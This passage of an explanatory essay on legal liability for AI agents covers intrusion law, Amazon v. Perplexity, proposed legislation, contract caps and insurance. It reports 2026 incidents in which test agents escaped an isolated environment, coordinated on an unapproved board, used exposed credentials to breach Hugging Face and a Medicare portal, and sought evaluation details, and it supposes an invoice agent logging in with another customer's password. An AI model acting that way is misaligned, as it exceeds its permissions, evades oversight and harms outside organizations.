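If the same faults had instead destroyed the driver's private photographs, the EU directive could apply to the software. The fraudster's part in the damage would not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the driver. The server operator could be liable for the missing check, and the agent's developer could be liable if the agent was unacceptably easy to manipulate. The claim against the company would probably still depend on fault, because the over-broad token is the company's own setting rather than a defect in a product it bought. But if the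 company had developed the agent for its own use, it could count as a manufacturer too.

Yao's test would give a different result again. Copying an identity card is unrelated to paying invoices, so it would look like a new goal, and the company would not be responsible for the agent's act. A court could hold the company responsible only by treating the over-broad token as the company's own carelessness.

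If a court finds both the company and the operator liable in negligence, the driver can generally recover the full $9,000 from either. Suppose the court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the operator and 40% to the company. The company's share is $3,600, but if the operator has gone bankrupt, the company may have to pay the operator's $5,400 as well.

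## Judging liability when an agent enters a system without permission

A claim under computer-intrusion law depends on whether a person entered a computer without permission and on what that person knew, whereas a negligence claim depends on how careful a firm was. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization, or by going beyond the access one has. "Protected" covers practically any computer on the internet.

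The law uses the same wording for criminal and civil cases. A victim can sue after losing at least $5,000, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). In a criminal case, the Justice Department expects its lawyers to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized, according to Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026).

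The invoice agent could cause trouble under this law in two ways. In the first, the company restores the agent's login to a supplier's portal whose terms ban automated visitors. The agent logs in to the company's own account, as the company told it to, and the portal's owner objects. In the second, a lookup fails, and the agent finds another customer's password in an email attachment and logs in with it, though nobody chose to give it that access. This is plausible because many models choose a more powerful tool after an error.

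### When the user sends the agent and the website objects

No federal appeals court had ruled on the first situation before *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not allow the company's AI products in the Amazon store. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Perplexity also chose not to send a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute.

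On 9 March 2026 a federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while a case continues. The court thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, and the users' permission did not change that (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). The order never took effect because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

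The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out:

1. The browser on the user's machine fetches a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back an instruction, such as which button to press.
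4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the user's browser.

The court held that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The Assistant's own actions could not count as access by Perplexity either, because the statute applies to access by a person, and the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

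The rule of lenity also supported this reading. Under that rule, courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, even in a civil case if the same words create a crime. Another reason for this reading was that Amazon's interpretation could have made ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity get in. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, although the California statute also covers causing someone else's access.

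The court had to distinguish its own 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, where a company that entered Facebook with its users' permission was liable because Facebook had told it to stop. The difference was that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers itself. Liability now depends heavily on where an agent runs. Two shopping agents could make the same purchase for the same customer, one through the customer's browser and the other from its developer's servers, and only the second developer would clearly be accessing the shop's computers. This distinction follows from the word "access" but has little to do with how much harm either agent does. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises developers to avoid connecting their own servers directly to other people's websites.

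The August decision was about whether Amazon was likely to win, so it did not end the case. The court also said it was not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then filed an amended complaint alleging that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with its own servers' activity (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had trimmed the lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones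 and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If Perplexity's servers do contact Amazon directly when the Assistant runs on those devices, the reasoning from August would not protect the company there.

The ruling is less reassuring for the invoice company than for Perplexity, because the invoice company is the user. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring computer-access claims against the users themselves. The invoice company has a valid login, so a portal operator that objects to its agent would probably find it easier to close the account or sue for breach of contract than to bring such a claim. The company can avoid the dispute by reading the portal's terms first and asking permission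 if they ban agents.

### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left a supposedly isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to do so (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). The evaluation group METR later found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack and more than 1,200 had used an unapproved message board to coordinate it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

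OpenAI accepted that its agents had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation told a panel in Washington that the agents were looking for information about how OpenAI evaluated their performance (Keith (2026), in *Panel*). OpenAI explained the incident as "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" and described it as the most severe of its kind that it had found, according to Dickinson Wright. The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame* reports that the company called it a "warning shot" in its August review.

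Hugging Face and Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, were both targets. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI says it has notified dozens of outside organizations about its agents' activity, which included using exposed credentials to get past access controls.

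The evidence is weaker for a May attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Independent researchers attributed it to OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI has said only that it is investigating.

Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' production systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Johnson's article also refers to hacks by models at Meta and Google.

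The disclosures led to lawsuits and political action, mostly aimed at OpenAI. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued the company under the California statute that Amazon had used and under the state's unfair competition law. OpenAI is contesting the suit, citing the technical report it published, a slowdown in its development work, and a model it held back for failing its safety standards. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to Altman about a planned subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

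### Why intent is hard to find

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if someone replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incident, they would read like an indictment with a confession in it. The comparison conveys how serious the conduct was. But an employee who breaks into a computer has a state of mind that a prosecutor can prove, which is the one thing missing from the real case.

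Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that a charge under the present Act would not be the right approach. No person at OpenAI or Anthropic directed or suggested the intrusions. The difficulty is almost the reverse of Amazon's:

| | *Amazon v. Perplexity* | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent ran | In the user's browser | In OpenAI's own test environment |
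| Did a person choose the access? | Yes, the user | No |
| Hardest thing to prove | That Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers | That anyone at OpenAI intended the access |

Treating the agent as a tool resolves less of the liability question in OpenAI's case than in Perplexity's. Perplexity's tool had a user who wanted to visit Amazon. OpenAI's agents had no outside user, so a court could more easily find that OpenAI's computers made the connection, but it would still have to find that a person intended them to.

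Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it didn't know they were capable of it, but that after several incidents, another incident is at least "knowing". This is a good argument that developers now know the risk. It is less convincing as proof that a developer was aware of the facts behind a particular access when it happened, which is what the Justice Department requires. Similarly, a delivery firm may know that some of its drivers will speed this year without knowing that a particular driver is speeding now.

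Consciously taking a serious risk is recklessness, and the Act makes it an offence to recklessly cause damage. But that offence also requires intentional, unauthorized access, so being reckless about whether an agent will break in isn't enough. A prosecutor would have a much better case if staff saw an intrusion in progress and let it continue.

A negligence claim avoids most of this, since the claimant has to prove carelessness but not intent. According to Keith's account of the panel, the Hugging Face incident raised the questions of whether OpenAI had isolated the training environment well enough, monitored the agents, and acted quickly once it discovered what they were doing. All three concern the company's own conduct, and its records should help to answer them. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told the panel that lawyers would pursue the company rather than the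 model.

A court would still have to decide how much monitoring was reasonable. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that agents do so much work so quickly that people often can't supervise them in detail, and that companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Negligence fits an unintended intrusion better, but it doesn't guarantee compensation. The limits on claims for purely financial loss apply here too, even where AB 316 stops a developer from blaming the agent's autonomy.

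### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026 Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill that would change the state of mind the law requires. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its main provisions. The bill would make companies and people liable, not software, despite the headline.

| | What would make a party liable |
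|---|---|
| CFAA today | Intentional access without authorization |
| Operator, under the bill | Knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss |
| Developer, under the bill | Failing to build in reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |

Under the legislation, developers would face both criminal and civil liability. The US and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time", and Hawley has said the legislation would raise criminal penalties.

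The rule for operators raises the question of who has to be reckless, since software can't be reckless in the legal sense. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley places the recklessness in how a company designs an agent or how a user deploys it. On that reading, a deployer that took sensible precautions would not be liable under the rule.

Hawley mainly argues that agents are products, and that a manufacturer whose reckless design shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room should pay for the damage. The threat of liability would make developers take more care in training. Hawley also objects to executives who warn that their products may get out of control but don't accept responsibility for the results. This argument is somewhat persuasive after the events of 2026, because the organizations whose systems the agents entered had no say in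 how OpenAI or Anthropic tested them.

Opponents reply that the bill would punish companies for acts they did not intend. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) argues that heavy penalties would slow American developers in their competition with China, and that only the person who commits a crime should answer for it. It compares the bill to holding a car maker liable when robbers use its car to get away. The comparison works when a criminal directs an agent to hack someone, but not in the Hugging Face case, where no criminal directed the agents and OpenAI was running them itself.

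A narrower objection, that the bill could send developers to prison for something close to negligence, is harder to answer. "Had reason to know" resembles the negligence standard, and criminal law usually reserves prison for people with a guiltier state of mind. Panelists at the October discussion warned against assigning criminal intent to a developer merely because its agent did something unlawful. The knowledge requirement may also exclude very few developers, since a model that writes good software can often find faults in it too. Most cases would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is a familiar test for awarding damages but a vague basis for imprisonment. The objection is therefore a better reason to limit the criminal part of the bill than to reject the civil part.

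The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's position conflicts with that of the White House and much of the Republican Party. Dickinson Wright still described the bill as a proposal on 9 November. If it hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

If it did pass, the invoice company would probably count as an operator. One login with another customer's password might be an accident, not recklessness. If the company saw that login in its records and left the agent running unchanged, a second one would look much more like recklessness. It would also be harder for the company to say that it didn't know, even under the present Act. The host should therefore block any login with a credential that the company didn't issue to the agent, and alert someone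 when the agent tries one. If a login succeeds anyway, the company should stop the agent, save the records and tell the account's owner.

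## Dividing losses in advance through contracts and insurance

Before an agent runs, the firms involved have usually accepted contracts that divide much of the loss from any mistake it makes. The invoice company may have built its agent on a model developer's API, or bought a finished product from an agent developer that pays the model developer. It also has contracts with the notes server's operator, the accounting software firm, its bank and its suppliers. If the company bought a finished product, it usually can't enforce the model developer's promises to the agent developer, because it isn't a party to that contract.

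### What the model developers' terms say

The clauses that matter most after a loss are liability caps, which limit what one party can recover from the other, and indemnities, which commit one party to cover another's losses, typically from third-party claims. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's services agreement, in a version apparently dated May 2025, divide the risk in similar ways but differ on gross negligence.

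| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for output | The customer decides whether output suits its purpose and where a person should review it | The customer is "solely responsible" for all use of output |
| Promise of quality | None | The service will match its documentation in all important respects |
| Cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Payments in the 12 months before the event |
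| Gross negligence | No exception to the cap | The cap doesn't apply |
| Developer's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims about its inputs or prohibited uses | Claims about its application, its content or use that breaches the agreement |

Both contracts also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, though OpenAI's makes some exceptions. Anthropic's exclusion also lists lost data, which would be a problem for a company whose agent deleted its database, as happened at PocketOS.

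Both developers' indemnities cover only intellectual property claims, so they don't cover a misdirected payment. They also exclude claims that arise from combining the service with technology the developer didn't provide, as when an agent uses a bank's API and an outside MCP server.

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, customers who use its agentic features decide what access and authority to give them, and are responsible for the resulting actions and transactions. Customers must provide oversight suited to the possible consequences, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. A company that let an agent pay invoices unattended would struggle to argue that OpenAI was responsible for supervising it.

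Dickinson Wright warns that one of the biggest AI providers, which it does not name, now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The wording matches Meta's commercial terms, which took effect on 30 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, customers "are solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of Meta's AI features. Separate terms require businesses to indemnify Meta against claims over their use of its customer service agents. These terms would matter to the invoice company if it answered suppliers through such an agent on WhatsApp, but not if its agent used another developer's model.

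Protection is even weaker for beta services. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for them to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. Google Cloud's limit is the lesser of $25,000 and the contract's ordinary cap, and OpenAI accepts no liability. The company should check whether any part of its agent is in beta before connecting the agent to the bank.

### Free servers and injured outsiders

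A free MCP server usually comes with an open-source licence. The MIT licence, one of the most common, provides software "as is", without warranty, and states that the software's authors are not liable for damages. If the company downloads a notes server under that licence and a missing check exposes the company's notes, it will probably have no contractual claim against anyone. However, a firm that hosts the same program for a fee can promise security and support in its own terms.

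These clauses don't bind an injured outsider, such as the driver whose identity card leaked, but an indemnity can affect who pays in the end. If the driver sued OpenAI over an invoice agent built on its API, OpenAI could ask the company to cover the claim, because the agent would probably count as the company's application.

If the company processes invoices for clients, it might owe a client the whole of a loss and recover only a small part from the agent developer. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) recommends that businesses selling AI-powered services define their scope, give realistic warranties, require human review where appropriate and draft their own limits on liability carefully.

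### Who bears a $400,000 mistake

Suppose the company bought its agent from an agent developer, later removed the payment limits, and the agent sends $400,000 to a fraudster's account. The bank recovers $150,000. The company still owes the real supplier, but it would have owed that money anyway, so its loss is:

```
$400,000 - $150,000 = $250,000
```

The company paid the agent developer $60,000 over the previous 12 months, and the contract caps liability at that amount. If the developer broke the contract and no exclusion applies, the company recovers $60,000 and bears the other $190,000. Different terms or facts would change the result:

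| Situation | Developer pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cap applies | $60,000 | $190,000 |
| An exclusion covers the whole loss | $0 | $250,000 |
| The developer gave an indemnity for intellectual property claims only | $60,000 | $190,000 |
| The developer gave an uncapped indemnity for unauthorized payments | $250,000 | $0 |
| The company proves gross negligence, and the contract then lifts the cap | $250,000 | $0 |
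| The company proves gross negligence, but the contract has no such exception | $60,000, unless the law overrides the cap | $190,000 |

The company may not even get the $60,000. The developer could argue that the payment was an indirect loss, or that the contract made the company responsible for every transaction. The company also has to prove a breach, which is difficult if the developer promised little about how the agent would perform.

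Gross negligence requires much more than an ordinary mistake. One wrong payment by a model whose outputs are known to vary would be weak evidence of it. The company would have a better case if the developer released an update knowing that it disabled the approval step. Even a liability cap with no exception for gross negligence may be unenforceable in such a case. Anthropic's terms, for example, apply their limits only as far as the law permits.

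The company's carelessness in removing the payment limits also matters. If a court held the developer responsible for half the loss, the developer's share would be $125,000, but the cap would reduce that to $60,000. The cap limits what the developer pays whenever its share exceeds 24% of the loss (60,000 / 250,000). To recover the whole loss, the company would need a cap of at least 4.2 times its annual fees.

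### What insurance still covers

Insurance could pay some of the remaining $190,000, but many policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI risks, which insurers call "silent AI" cover. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Douglas) cites a report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks is in such policies. Silent cover can help a policyholder, but it can also lead to a dispute after a loss (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

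Insurers have begun to remove this cover, starting with general liability policies, which mainly cover injury, property damage and certain claims such as defamation. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* sets out what each one removes:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI.
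- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work.

These exclusions would make little difference to the $400,000 payment, because a general liability policy doesn't normally cover money the company itself loses. They matter more if an agent defames someone or controls equipment that injures a person.

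Some insurers want broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI (aicentral, *The coverage gap*). Since accounting and email software increasingly includes AI, an exclusion that broad could affect claims that have little to do with an agent. AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, but said it had no immediate plans to do so. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

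Other policies may still pay. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) explains that cyber insurance and technology errors and omissions insurance, a form of professional cover for faulty technology services, may respond to AI losses. The company should check its policies against the losses its agent could cause:

| Loss | Policy to check | What could prevent payment |
|---|---|---|
| Money sent to a fraudster | Crime policy, or a cyber policy that covers fraudulent transfers | A low limit, or wording that requires the fraudster to have deceived an employee |
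| A supplier's personal data leaked | Cyber | An AI exclusion, or a dispute over silent wording |
| A client's money lost through the company's service | Errors and omissions | An AI exclusion, or a service the policy doesn't describe |
| Injury or damaged property | General liability | One of the ISO exclusions |

If a policy paid $100,000 for fraudulent transfers, the company would still bear $90,000 after the developer's $60,000.

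Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions are also spreading through errors and omissions policies and that most clients haven't checked their cover. The change can come at an ordinary renewal. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* warns that a new policy may move AI losses under a lower limit or into a separate AI endorsement (an addition that changes the policy's terms).

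A few insurers sell dedicated AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and Armilla began selling cover for AI failures through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Most companies haven't bought such a policy, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company gathers evidence to help insurers price AI risk (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). A buyer should ask whether the policy covers the company's own losses as well as outsiders' claims, and whether it covers harm from actions the agent was permitted to take.

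Insurers also ask about a company's controls. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, for example, links its cover to AIUC-1, a standard for agents that involves independent testing. Kenneally says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has a product to sell, but the general point is plausible, because an agent misled by an email still signs in with valid credentials. An insurer would learn more about the invoice agent from payment limits, an inventory of tools, test results and complete logs than from a strong password policy.

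### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

Voluntary insurance doesn't help a victim if the firm responsible didn't buy any and can't afford to pay. Cristian Trout (2024) proposed making developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and requiring them to insure that liability. The proposal is based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States.

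Under that Act, the operator of a large reactor must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes to a shared pool, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together the two layers provide more than $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress decides what to do about any further losses.

The main argument for such a pool is that some AI losses could be too large and too closely connected for ordinary insurance. As aicentral reports, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but can't price a fault in a widely used model that causes thousands of claims at once. A pool could spread that cost and pay victims without long disputes over which firm was careless. Insurers or the other members would also have a reason to inspect each developer's safety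 measures.

But nuclear reactors are few, licensed and easy to identify, while anyone can copy an open model and run an agent on it. The pool might also have few members, and a fault in a method they all use could cause losses for several of them at once. If liability is capped, victims may not be paid for losses above the cap, and developers have less incentive to prevent the worst accidents. If every developer pays the same contribution, careful firms subsidize careless ones.

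Another option is to require each deployer to insure its agent, as drivers must insure their cars. That would cover more everyday harm, but only if insurers are willing to sell the policies, and many are moving towards broad exclusions for AI. Anat Lior, a law professor who advises the insurer Relm, told Douglas that insurers could instead adapt existing policies as they learn more about AI. For ordinary losses, adapting policies seems more practical than creating a new pool.

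A pool for catastrophes is easier to justify, particularly for the few developers whose models could harm thousands of organizations at once. It would not cover the $250,000, because Price-Anderson compensates outsiders for nuclear harm, not businesses for their own failed payments.

### Clauses to settle before launch

A small company can rarely change a large model developer's standard terms. It has a better chance with the agent developer and the operator of the notes server, especially before it signs. Four clauses matter most:

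| Clause | What the company should ask for |
|---|---|
| Logs | The same access, retention and preservation terms from the agent developer as from the notes server's operator |
| Notice of changes | Warning before a new model, default setting or tool description takes effect, with time to test it and a right to keep the old version meanwhile |
| Incident cooperation | A contact who answers at any hour, a deadline for reporting faults, and help with bank recalls, insurers and outsiders' claims |
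| Caps | An amount based on what the agent could lose, with exceptions for gross negligence and payments outside its permissions |

Standard terms may not cover these points. OpenAI's agreement, for instance, promises notice of an update that materially reduces the service's functionality, but an update could change how often the agent pays the wrong account without removing any function.

The agent developer may refuse a higher cap or charge more for it, since it would be risking $400,000 to earn $60,000 in fees. The company can instead limit how much the agent can lose. If the payment program allows $20,000 of unattended payments a day, and staff check the bank statement often enough to stop a fault within three days, the agent can misdirect at most $60,000, which equals the existing cap. The company would still have to prove that the developer was liable.
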